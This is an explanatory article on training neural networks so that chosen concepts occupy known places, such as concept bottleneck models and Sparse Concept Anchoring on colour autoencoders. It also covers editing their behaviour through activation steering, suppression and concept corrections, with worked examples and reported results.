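# Training neural networks to group concepts so that behaviour can be edited through activations

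## What is a grouped concept, and what is an activation edit?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It represents what it learns about a concept, such as dogs or refusing a dangerous request, as patterns in the numbers it computes. Ordinary training doesn't fix in advance which of those numbers will represent the concept. Trained grouping is any training method that gathers what the network represents about a chosen concept into a part of the network chosen beforehand. People who use these methods hope to change the finished network's behaviour through activation edits, which alter the numbers in that part while the network runs, with no further training.

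### Activations and the residual stream

A network takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, usually applies a simple non-linear step such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers. Training adjusts the weights, or parameters, a little at a time until the outputs come close to the desired ones.

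Once training ends, a network's weights stay the same for every input, but the numbers that a hidden layer produces change with the input. A photograph of a dog and a photograph of a bridge produce different lists of numbers, and each list is called an activation. One can picture an activation as an arrow in a space with one axis, or dimension, per number, so a list of three numbers would be an arrow in ordinary three-dimensional space. In *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, Ye and Cui (2026) retrained Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, so that its behaviour could be edited through its activations, which have 3,072 dimensions at each of its 32 layers.

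Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector's running contents the residual stream. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and everything earlier layers have written, and what one layer writes stays there unless a later layer cancels it. An edit at one layer therefore reaches all the layers after it. But a later layer can recompute the removed information from whatever else is in the stream and write it back, which is one reason to edit at many layers at once.

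### Where ordinary training puts a concept

Most editing methods rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. On this view the strength of a concept in a given activation is the distance that the activation reaches along the concept's direction. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a concept direction of length 1, that distance is the dot product *h·v*: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the products. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form of the hypothesis, on which some concepts have approximate directions of this kind, from a strong form on which all or nearly all do. Somebody who wants to edit one concept needs only the weak form, provided that it holds for that concept. (Some concepts seem to need several dimensions, in which case a subspace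 takes the place of the single direction.)

Ordinary training already groups concepts to some extent. The best-known example is in word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Related concepts tend to lie near one another, and Fraser and Wielopolski (2025) build on that tendency in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*. They expect that if one concept's position is fixed, related concepts will settle around it.

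Ordinary training does not determine where in the residual stream a concept is represented, because the residual stream has no special axes. If you rotated the whole space and applied the matching rotation to every set of weights that reads from it or writes to it, the network would behave exactly the same, but its weights and activations would have different values. So there is no reason for dimension 17 to stand for anything in particular, and two training runs that learn the same concept may well put it in different places.

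A network can also store more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to store five features of the input in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The overlap causes interference, since an activation along one direction also registers faintly on its neighbours, but rare features seldom occur together, so the errors stay small. Elhage and colleagues warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries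 over to real networks. However, language models have far more to represent than they have dimensions, and they commonly contain single neurons that respond to several unrelated things.

Researchers usually test whether a network represents a concept with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations to predict whether the concept is present. Under superposition, a probe can score poorly on a concept that the network does represent. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes as its smallest example two features that share one dimension, where the first raises the value by 1 and the second lowers it by 1. A rule that reads positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both occur together. If each feature occurs on 1% of inputs, this rule accounts for about 99% of the variation in each, whereas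 the best linear rule accounts for at most 50%, however rare the features are.

A good probe score shows that the concept can be read off the activations, but the network itself may not use what the probe reads. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale and place successful probing near the bottom. Claims near the top require intervening on the feature, as an activation edit does, and measuring the effect on behaviour.

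### Three ways to group a concept in training

One way to train a grouping is to label the units of a layer. In a concept bottleneck model, each number in one hidden layer stands for a concept that a person has named, and training pushes that number towards human labels for that concept. Ye and Cui applied the idea to only 16 of Phi-3-Mini's 3,072 dimensions and left the rest free.

Another form pulls examples towards a chosen location. The trainer picks a direction *v*, labels some examples of the concept, and adds a penalty to the training objective that shrinks as the activations of those examples align with *v*. Fraser and Wielopolski's method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, uses the penalty 1 − *h·v*, where *h* is an activation of length 1, so the penalty is zero when *h* equals *v*.

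The remaining form restricts which parameters an example can update and leaves the activations alone. In gradient routing, examples of the concept update only a reserved part of the network, so whatever the network learns from them must be stored there.

None of these guarantees that the chosen place holds only the chosen concept, or that the concept appears nowhere else. A number labelled "dog" may also carry information about parks and leashes, and later layers may come to rely on that information. This extra information is called leakage, and it can spoil an edit even when the edit targets the right place.

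### The edits themselves

Four simple edits cover most of the experiments. The last column below shows the result of applying each one to *h* = (0.8, 0.6, 0), with the concept on the first axis, so *v* = (1, 0, 0).

| Edit | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a direction | *h′* = *h* + λ*v* | (1.3, 0.6, 0) for λ = 0.5 |
| Suppression | *h′* = *h* − (*h·v*)*v* | (0, 0.6, 0) |
| Clamping | *h′ᵢ* = *c* for each chosen dimension *i* | (1, 0.6, 0) for *c* = 1 on the first dimension |
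| Zero ablation | *h′ᵢ* = 0 for each chosen dimension *i* | (0, 0.6, 0) |

Adding a direction is the most popular of these edits in the more than 130 papers surveyed in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025). It is the usual way of steering, which means pushing the output towards a concept (λ above zero) or away from it (λ below zero). The push is the same size whatever the input contains. With λ = −0.8, the edit exactly removes the concept from the example above, but it also turns (0, 1, 0), which contains none of the concept, into (−0.8, 1, 0).

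Suppression, which Wehner and colleagues call vector rejection, measures how much of the concept is in the activation and subtracts that amount, so (0, 1, 0) passes through unchanged. Clamping replaces the existing value with one the editor chooses, which can force a concept on as well as off. It requires a list of dimensions that stand for the concept, so it suits networks whose training assigned those dimensions. Zero ablation is clamping with the value zero, and it does the same thing as suppression when the concept occupies a single axis.

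Besides the formula, the editor has to choose which layers and tokens to edit. Wehner and colleagues report that steering at every token can work better than steering at one, but does more harm to the model's general abilities.

All four edits leave the weights unchanged, and turning an edit off restores the original network, so an operator could apply it to one request and skip it for the next. A weight edit changes the parameters permanently. One kind sets to zero the weights that write to and read from a chosen dimension. Another replaces a weight matrix *W* that writes to the residual stream with *W* − *vv*ᵀ*W*, which prevents that component from writing anything along *v*.

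A weight edit and an activation edit on the same dimension may have different results if the network changes the activation between the points where the two edits apply. Some networks rescale each activation to length 1. If zeroed weights remove the first number before the rescaling, the example becomes (0, 0.6, 0) and then (0, 1, 0), which strengthens the second concept. Suppressing the first number after the rescaling leaves (0, 0.6, 0), which is shorter than any activation that the later layers received in training.

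### Why a known location might help

Suppose the first coordinate stands for dogs and the second for outdoor settings, and a text about a dog in a park produces *h* = (0.8, 0.6, 0). If training put dogs on the first axis, the editor knows that *v* = (1, 0, 0). Suppression gives (0, 0.6, 0), which removes the dog component and leaves the outdoor component unchanged.

Without trained grouping, the editor has to work with a post hoc direction, which is estimated from the finished network. A common method is to run the network on texts that contain the concept and texts that do not, then take the difference between the two average activations. If the concept is dogs, and the dog texts mostly take place outdoors and the others indoors, the difference will mix dogs with outdoor settings. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that even when a concept has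 a direction, an estimate from a limited set of examples may pick up other factors that occur alongside it.

Say that the estimate comes out as *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which also has length 1. Then *h·u* = 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and suppression along *u* gives

(0.8 − 0.96 × 0.6, 0.6 − 0.96 × 0.8, 0) = (0.224, −0.168, 0).

The edit leaves more than a quarter of the dog component in place. It also moves the outdoor component, which it was not meant to change, from 0.6 to slightly below zero. Worse, it now changes the activations for texts with no dog in them. For example, a purely outdoor scene, (0, 1, 0), becomes (−0.48, 0.36, 0).

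That estimate is off by a large angle, about 53 degrees. Using a direction only 16 degrees off, (0.96, 0.28, 0), turns the original example into roughly (−0.10, 0.34, 0). This edit almost removes the dog, so it would pass a test that checks only for dogs, but it also removes about 44% of the outdoor setting.

Even an edit along a concept's exact direction affects other concepts if their directions overlap with it. Suppose one feature is suppressed along its true direction in the pentagon of five features in two dimensions. By simple geometry, the two nearest features keep about 90% of their strength along their own directions, and the two on the far side keep about 35%. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) treats directions at right angles as the ideal case, in which an edit to one concept leaves the others alone. A training method that only moves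 a concept to a known place gives the editor the right *v*, but doesn't by itself stop other concepts from overlapping with it.

The network may also hold a second copy of the concepts. Ye and Cui point out that the 3,056 dimensions they left free had ample room to represent the same five concepts again, in which case the labelled dimensions would have been correct and easy to read but would have had no influence on the output. Making *v* more precise does not solve this problem.

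### What counts as a successful edit

An edit has to be both effective and selective. If somebody suppresses the concept of dogs, the network should stop writing about dogs but write about cats, parks and everything else as before. *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models* (Stoehr, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses two similar criteria. Given the prompt "Rome is in", an edit is effective if it flips the model's preference between "Italy" and "France", and faithful if it leaves the probabilities of unrelated words roughly unchanged. The two criteria conflicted in the experiments, where the edits that were most effective on the prompts used to fit them tended to be less faithful on new prompts.

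The third measure is how much the network's ordinary performance suffers. An edit may make the network worse at its general job while it is switched on. Trained grouping, unlike post hoc directions, may also make the network worse before anybody edits anything, because it reserves capacity or adds a competing objective to the training. For language models the standard yardstick is perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. Ye and Cui's 16 labelled dimensions raised it from 11.04 to 11.16, a small increase that affects every user of the model, whether or not they want the edit.

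A successful edit can be taken as evidence for two different claims. The first is that people can edit a grouped concept, meaning that if they train the network and alter the chosen place, the behaviour changes as intended. The second is that the grouping made the concept editable. Results that support the first claim often provide no evidence for the second, because people can edit ordinary networks too. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, successfully steered Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with no trained grouping, towards about 95% of 512 concepts by adding directions found after training.

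The same experiments also show where grouping might still help. Earlier methods had steered the model on fewer than half of those concepts, and the outcome depended on details that look trivial. Estimating the direction from one formatting token near the end of the prompt worked for about three quarters of the concepts in the "fears" category, but estimating it from another formatting token two places later worked for about a tenth. If training fixed the location, the editor would not have to search for one that works. The 95% figure also counts answers that expressed the concept, so it measures the edit's effect on the target but not its selectivity, which was the problem in the example of the dog and the park.

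Even a clean edit in a grouped network does not settle the second claim, because edits at other places in a model may work just as well, as Stoehr and colleagues note. Testing the claim requires training two networks on the same data and task, one with grouping and one without, and applying the best available edit to each. The two edits should then be compared on selectivity and lost overall performance when they have the same effect on the target.

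## Do corrections to a labelled concept layer change the prediction?

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers in which every prediction passes through a layer of labelled concepts. If the network gets a concept wrong, a person can overwrite it with the true value, and the later layers then recompute the prediction. This is a form of clamping, except that the person chooses the value separately for each image by looking at it. Predicting concepts first was already an old idea in 2020, but earlier versions were less accurate than ordinary networks.

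### Two losses and three ways to train

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an X-ray, and produces *k* numbers, one per concept. The second, *f*, takes only those *k* numbers and produces the answer, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). To turn an ordinary network into a bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues resize one of its layers to *k* units and add a concept loss, which measures how far *g*(*x*) is from human labels for the concepts. The existing task loss measures how far the final answer is from the right one.

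They compared three training schemes:

- Independent training teaches *g* to predict the concepts and separately teaches *f* to predict the answer from the true concepts. The two parts meet only after training, when *f* starts to receive *g*'s predictions.
- Sequential training teaches *g* in the same way, then trains *f* on *g*'s predictions, mistakes included.
- Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. With a small λ, the concept units can drift away from their labels whenever that helps with the task.

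### A correction, step by step

Suppose a radiologist uses a bottleneck model to grade knee arthritis, and *f* is 0.8 × (joint space narrowing) + 0.5 × (bone spurs).

1. *g* processes the X-ray and outputs 1 for narrowing and 2 for bone spurs.
2. *f* computes 0.8 + 1.0 = 1.8.
3. The radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, and overwrites the 2 with 0.
4. *f* runs again on (1, 0) and outputs 0.8.

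Editing the value for bone spurs can change the answer because *f* takes only the concept values as input. The X-ray doesn't go through *g* again, and the value for narrowing stays the same, even if narrowing and bone spurs usually occur together and a mistake about one is a reason to doubt the other.

When *f* reads raw scores instead of probabilities, there is no true value to copy in. Koh and colleagues instead set the score to the 95th percentile of its training values if the concept was present, and to the 5th percentile if it was absent.

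### Knees and birds

Their first task was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3, using 36,369 knee X-rays and ten concepts that radiologists use to assign the grade. The second was to identify 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The table gives the errors before any corrections. For knees, the error is the root mean square error (RMSE), roughly the typical distance from the right grade.

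| Training | Knee error, in grades | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

Correcting only two concepts reduced the knee error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. The researchers corrected the concepts in a fixed order, which they chose by measuring how much each correction helped on separate X-rays.

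The independently trained model did slightly worse than the other two with no corrections, and better than both once all ten concepts were corrected. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) repeated the knee experiment in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* and measured the independent model's error as 0.44 with predicted concepts and 0.16 with true ones. This pattern makes sense because independent training trains *f* on true values, which are what a correction supplies, while the other schemes train it on *g*'s predictions, which have a different distribution. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 in joint training, correcting the concepts made the knee predictions slightly worse.

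For birds, Koh and colleagues corrected related attributes together (such as all the wing colours) and took the groups in random order. They had to correct several groups to get a large gain, and corrections again helped the independent model most. A joint model whose *f* took probabilities as input instead of raw scores responded better to corrections than the usual joint model, but it misidentified 22.4% of birds without corrections. Replacing the knee model's three-layer *f* with a single linear layer made corrections less effective, and they could not explain why.

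Both tasks make the method look better than it is. The bird attributes came from a majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. The "true" value of an attribute therefore partly reveals the species. Many of the knee concepts had no labels for patients whose knees never reached a certain grade, and the researchers filled these in as zero, so some of the true values also depend on the grade. The corrections came from the labels, without the mistakes a person would make.

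Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes on the ordinary networks. The probes got about 9% of the bird attributes wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models. Even with an accurate probe, Koh and colleagues saw no clear way to change one concept in an ordinary network without affecting the rest. Laguna and colleagues later proposed a way to do this.

### How a correct value can lower accuracy

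The failure at λ = 0.01 is a symptom of leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five". They then removed every four and five from the data. Both true concept values were now zero for every image, so a predictor that used only them could do no better than guess. Yet a bottleneck model trained sequentially got 69% right.

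The reason is that *g* outputs probabilities, which depend on how much an image looks like a four. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that *g* gives "is a four" a probability of 0.10 for a typical even digit and 0.02 for a typical odd one. Then *f* can learn to answer "even" whenever the probability exceeds 0.05. No digit in the data is a four, so correcting the concept sets its value to 0 for every image, which is accurate but erases the information *f* was using. As a result, *f* always answers "odd", and accuracy falls to 50%.

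*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports this kind of fall on artificial data whose concepts carry no information about the answer. A model that used probabilities was highly accurate, but one that rounded them to 0 or 1 was only about 50% accurate. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines the amount of leakage as how far a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor that uses only the true concepts. By that definition, the digit model had 19 percentage points of leakage.

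Margeloiu and colleagues found far more leakage under joint training. They trained knee models with a single concept each. Predicting from the true value of that concept alone gave an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, barely worse than the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. So whichever concept they chose, its single value carried most of the network's information about the knee's severity. The one-concept models trained independently or sequentially had errors close to those from the true concept value.

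One natural remedy is to add unlabelled units to the layer to hold the missing information. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this on a task whose answer depended on three independent concepts, only two of which had labels. The extra unit did not reliably learn the third concept, and it sometimes carried information about the two labelled ones. Rounding the concepts to 0 or 1 removes the leakage in the digit example, but they found that rounded concepts can still carry a surprising amount of extra information if there are enough of them.

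### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin proposed in 2020, determines only where in a layer a concept is represented. It removes the correlations between the layer's dimensions and rotates the layer so that examples of a chosen concept score highest along a chosen axis. Removing the correlations was meant to make each axis represent a single concept.

Mahinpei and colleagues tested whitening on the task of deciding whether a digit is less than four, with one axis aligned to "is a one" and another to "is a two". Whitening worked as designed, but they could still predict any of the concepts "one", "two" and "three" from any of the dimensions. One cause is that uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. If *z* is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then *z* and *z*² are uncorrelated, although *z* determines *z*². The other cause is that the standard check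 for purity reduces each concept's representation to a single number, but the later layers receive the whole representation.

A more basic problem for anyone correcting a concept is that whitening identifies which axis to edit but doesn't tie any value on that axis to "present" or "absent". A bottleneck model learns to output particular values for these states, so the editor knows what to write. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) left the method out of its experiments because whitening offers no clear mechanism for intervening.

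### Keeping the extra information

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues instead designed concept embedding models to let the extra information through and stop corrections from destroying it. These models represent each concept with two vectors, *c*⁺ for when it is present and *c*⁻ for when it is absent, and a probability *p* that it is present. The later layers receive the mixture *p* *c*⁺ + (1 − *p*) *c*⁻. If the network outputs *p* = 0.1 for a concept that is present, a person sets *p* to 1, and the later layers receive *c*⁺ alone.

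The network computes both vectors separately for each image. In the digit example, correcting "is a four" to absent would select *c*⁻, which can still differ between odd and even digits, so *f* would still have that information. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that these models gained more from corrections than standard bottleneck models did, and that their accuracy matched or beat that of networks trained without concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) compares several kinds of model on the bird data with only 22 concepts, too few to determine the species. The embedding models and others designed to leak benefited from corrections about as much as, or more than, independently trained models with very little leakage.

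But a correction that preserves the extra information also has less control over the answer, since whatever remains in *c*⁺ or *c*⁻ can still influence it. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) tests for this by deliberately setting concepts to wrong values, which should greatly reduce accuracy if the prediction depends on the concepts. Accuracy fell less in a concept embedding model than in the paper's own model, LDCBM, which is designed to stop information from bypassing the concepts. Tests that use only correct values can miss this problem. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) argues that poor results from corrections always indicate leakage, but that good results do not rule it out.

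### Rehearsing corrections during training

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also introduced RandInt, which randomly replaces predicted concepts with their true values during training, so that the later layers are trained on corrected concepts. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) extended this idea to "intervention-aware" concept embedding models. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) describe that approach as simulating corrections during training, and say one drawback is that it needs an extra, compute-intensive model to sample them.

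Verghese and colleagues studied the effect of correcting only some of the concepts, as most users would if there were dozens. Their models had labelled concept units plus unlabelled units for everything else, and a correction changed only the labelled ones. *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that leakage does not harm corrections under certain conditions, chiefly that the information about each concept is in that concept's own units. Verghese and colleagues proved that a correction can increase the loss by an arbitrarily large amount even when these conditions hold almost perfectly.

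Corrections can fail because *f* learns to use the labelled and unlabelled units together. Suppose an unlabelled unit switches on for blurry photographs, where *g* usually gets the wing colour wrong, and *f* has learned to reverse the wing colour whenever that unit is on. If a person then enters the right colour, *f* will reverse that too.

The researchers tried two kinds of rehearsal on the bird data, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. In the first, the training objective also includes the task loss computed with all 50 concepts corrected. Correcting all the concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198 without this term and lowered it by 0.0019 with it. However, when the researchers corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders, 91.2% of those sequences had at least one point where the loss was higher than with no corrections.

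The second kind corrects a random set of concepts, then one more, and penalises the network if the loss goes up. Using both kinds lowered the share of sequences with a harmful point to 51.4%. The average worst increase along a sequence fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, so the remaining harm was slight. Accuracy without corrections stayed at about 78%. Corrections did more harm when the labelled concepts left more of the answer unexplained.

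Other recent work instead tries to keep the extra information out of the concept layer. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) finds that ordinary bottleneck models can make more errors after several corrections, and that penalising the extra information helps. The models in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), which used a similar penalty, became steadily more accurate as more groups of bird attributes were corrected.

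### How well corrections work now

Most recent experiments still take their corrections from the labels, which can make the gains look large. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, the bottleneck is a written caption, and the correction adds one concept typical of the right class, which requires already knowing that class. This correction raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on images from the 20 classes that the models most often got wrong.

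*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares sources of corrections on an artificial task about robots. One bottleneck model was 84.5% accurate without corrections. With at most one correction per robot, accuracy rose to 91.8% if the corrections were perfect and to 88.6% if they came from an expert, but fell to 83.9% if they came from a language model. Further expert corrections lowered accuracy, to 86.0% when the expert corrected every concept that the model was uncertain about. Further perfect corrections did not lower accuracy, so testing only with perfect corrections hides a limit on how many concepts a fallible person should correct.

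Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested bottleneck models with 705 people. One group sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and another told apart two species of sparrow. Each person judged ten items, eight of which the model got right. The models had only six concepts, to keep the task manageable. The table shows how often the participants' final answers were right.

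| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Its answer | 81% | 79% |
| Its answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Its answer and concepts, which people could edit | 83% | 83% |

Being able to edit the concepts added at most one point over just seeing them. About a third of the people who could edit never did. The others judged reasonably well what to change, at least with the birds, where participants changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. On sparrows, people were right 88% of the time when they had made an edit and 79% when they had not, but there was no such gap for emails (82% and 83%). The sparrow gap is weak evidence that editing helps, because people chose when to edit, and those who did may have been trying harder. Bogani and colleagues suggest that editing helps most when people find the task difficult and the concepts are easy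 to see. People can reasonably disagree about whether an email conveys time pressure, but not about whether a sparrow's chest is striped.

### What the bottleneck costs

Corrections change the prediction most reliably when *f* takes only the concepts as input and has learned to use their true values. Koh and colleagues warned that a side path from the input to the answer would make it impossible to edit one concept cleanly, because the side path might also carry information about that concept. A transformer's residual stream provides such a path around any small set of labelled dimensions, which is a problem for language models with a built-in concept layer, such as Steerling-8B.

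If the side path is closed off, the labelled concepts have to contain everything the task needs. The ten knee concepts nearly did, and the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy there. The bird attributes worked less well. The independently trained model, which responded best to corrections, misidentified 24.0% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. It's hard to imagine a list of concepts complete enough for general text.

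Concept bottlenecks also need many labels. The knee models were trained on 21,340 X-rays with ten concepts each, or more than 213,000 concept values. Someone who wants to control only one or two concepts has little use for most of these labels. Fraser and Wielopolski cite this need for full supervision as a drawback of concept bottlenecks. Their method, Sparse Concept Anchoring, uses labels on fewer than 0.1% of the training examples for each concept it places.

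## Can a few labels fix where a concept sits?

Sparse Concept Anchoring needs few labels because it fixes the position of only one or two concepts and lets training arrange the rest. Fraser and Wielopolski tested it on autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce an input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Each input was a colour, given as three numbers between 0 and 1 for the amounts of red, green and blue. An encoder turned each colour into four or five numbers, and a decoder turned those back into a colour. Fraser and Wielopolski chose "red" as the concept to position. If the method works, an edit at that position should stop the network from reproducing red without affecting other colours.

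### The penalties

Before the decoder reads an activation, the network divides it by its own length. Every activation *h* therefore has length 1 and lies on the surface of a hypersphere, a sphere with more than three dimensions. The dot product *h·v* then depends only on the angle between *h* and the concept direction *v*. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. Fixing the length removes one degree of freedom, so a colour made of three numbers needs a middle layer with at least four dimensions.

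Training minimises the sum of the reconstruction error (the squared distance between the original colour and the output), a separation penalty that spreads the activations out, and penalties that place the chosen concepts.

The separation penalty is the average of (*hᵢ·hⱼ*)¹⁰⁰ over all pairs of colours in a batch of 64. Because of the high exponent, it affects only close neighbours. A pair of activations 10 degrees apart adds about 0.22 to the sum being averaged, while a pair 30 degrees apart adds less than a millionth. Without this penalty, the activations would cluster in small regions of the sphere, and an edit aimed at one colour would affect many others.

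The table shows the penalties used to position concepts, with their values for two made-up activations. Here *v* = (1, 0, 0, 0), the subspace is the first two dimensions, and the repulsion penalties push activations away from the direction −*v* and the first dimension.

| Penalty | Formula | Applies to | (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 1 − *h·v* | Labelled examples | 0.4 | 1.6 |
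| Subspace | Sum of *hᵢ*² outside the chosen dimensions | Labelled examples | 0 | 0 |
| Repulsion from a direction *u* | max(0, *h·u*) | All examples | 0 | 0.6 |
| Repulsion from dimensions | Sum of *hᵢ*² inside the chosen dimensions | All examples | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The anchor penalty pulls labelled reds towards the first axis. The subspace penalty suits concepts that don't fit on a single line, such as hues, which form a circle from red through yellow, green and blue back to red. In some experiments, Fraser and Wielopolski also labelled about 108 examples as "vibrant" (bright and strongly coloured) and used this penalty to confine them to the first two dimensions, where the network arranged them as a colour wheel. The repulsion penalties keep other concepts out of a chosen place and need no labels because they apply to every example.

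### Eighty-three noisy labels

To imitate cheap and unreliable labelling, Fraser and Wielopolski assigned the labels at random. Each time a colour (*r*, *g*, *b*) came up in training, its chance of getting the label "red" was

0.08 × [*r*(1 − *g*/2 − *b*/2)]⁸.

Pure red got the label 8% of the time, orange (1, 0.5, 0) 0.8%, and yellow (1, 1, 0) 0.03%. About 83 of the 96,064 training examples, or 0.09%, received the label.

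That percentage makes the method seem to need fewer labels than it did. The training data contained only 512 different colours, each appearing about 188 times, and 83 labels is not a tiny number next to 512. The noise was also mild, because although the labels missed most of the reds, they were almost never applied to a colour far from red.

Training with few labels still took manual work. Fraser and Wielopolski varied the strength of each penalty during training, on schedules they tuned by hand while watching how the activations moved. They could not find fixed strengths that worked well in any of the experiments.

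### Suppressing red

For the main test, they trained 60 networks from different random starting points, with red anchored to the first of four dimensions and vibrant colours confined to the first two. *Experiment 2.4.1*, the notebook for this test, lists the errors of the one network they chose to report. The error is the average squared difference over the three colour values. It was close to zero for every colour before any edit. The table shows how much it rose after suppression and after a weight edit that set the first dimension's weights to zero.

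| Colour | Suppression | Zeroed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.284 | 0.333 |
| Orange | 0.154 | 0.137 |
| Pink | 0.158 | 0.148 |
| Yellow | 0.046 | 0.031 |
| Lime | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Teal | 0.000 | 0.140 |
| Cyan | 0.000 | 0.341 |
| Azure | 0.000 | 0.153 |
| Purple | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Grey | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Suppression disrupted red and left lime, cyan, purple and grey unchanged. Fraser and Wielopolski had predicted an error of about 1/4 for red. Suppose that pure red sits exactly at (1, 0, 0, 0). Suppression turns it into (0, 0, 0, 0), so the decoder has only its biases to work with, which are constants that its layers add whatever the input. If the biases alone produce middle grey, the output for red is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the error is

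[(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)²] / 3 = 1/4.

This is a prediction that depends on the guess about middle grey, though they call it a theoretical bound. Black would give an error of 1/3, and cyan, the opposite of red, an error of 1. In the reported network, red came out as dark grey, which fits an error somewhat above 1/4.

The damage to orange and pink was more than half the damage to red. Fraser and Wielopolski consider this correct, because both colours are partly red. Suppression moves an activation by a distance of *h·v*, so if the decoder is roughly linear, the squared error should rise with the square of the colour's similarity to red. They scored each network by R², the share of the variation in its errors that this rule explains.

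A high R² means that how red a colour is predicts how much the edit damages it, but other colours may be damaged too. Removing red while keeping orange would require a narrower edit, and the paper describes one that changes an activation only if it lies within a chosen angle of *v*.

The reported network had an R² of 0.99, the highest of the 60 networks. Fraser and Wielopolski first narrowed the 60 to the Pareto frontier, the four that no other network outdid on selectivity, reconstruction and placement taken together. They then picked the most selective of the four. The choice matters little here, because the average R² was 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the worst network scored 0.88.

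Because suppression shortens activations, Fraser and Wielopolski also tried an activation edit that keeps the length at 1. It rotates *h* away from *v* and replaces it with

*h′* = *m* *v* + √(1 − *m*²) *u*,

where *u* is the part of *h* perpendicular to *v*, rescaled to length 1, and *m* is the amount of red to keep. In *Experiment 2.4.1*, with *m* close to zero, this raised red's error by 0.333 and orange's by 0.135. It did not affect cyan.

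### Why deleting red also deleted cyan

Zeroing the weights damaged cyan as badly as red, because the network had placed cyan at the opposite end of red's axis, near (−1, 0, 0, 0). Zeroing a dimension removes negative values as well as positive ones. As a made-up example, suppose cyan is at (−0.99, 0.1, 0.1, 0). Zeroing the first number leaves (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0), which becomes (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0) when rescaled to length 1. That point belongs to another colour, so the decoder outputs that colour.

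Suppression spared cyan because the code in *Experiment 2.4.1* applies the usual formula only when *h·v* is positive, which leaves everything on cyan's side of the sphere unchanged. Without that condition, the formula would also reduce cyan to almost nothing, because it removes the component along *v* whether it is positive or negative. An activation edit can include a condition like this because it runs afresh on each input. By contrast, *Experiment 2.8*, a later notebook in the same series, notes that deleting a dimension affects all of it, not just the positive direction.

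When Fraser and Wielopolski anchored red and placed no constraint on vibrant colours, zeroing the weights still raised cyan's error by 0.25, so the colour wheel did not cause the increase. The anchor penalty pulls red to one end of an axis but does not keep other colours off the rest of it, and the far end is a natural place for cyan, the colour least like red.

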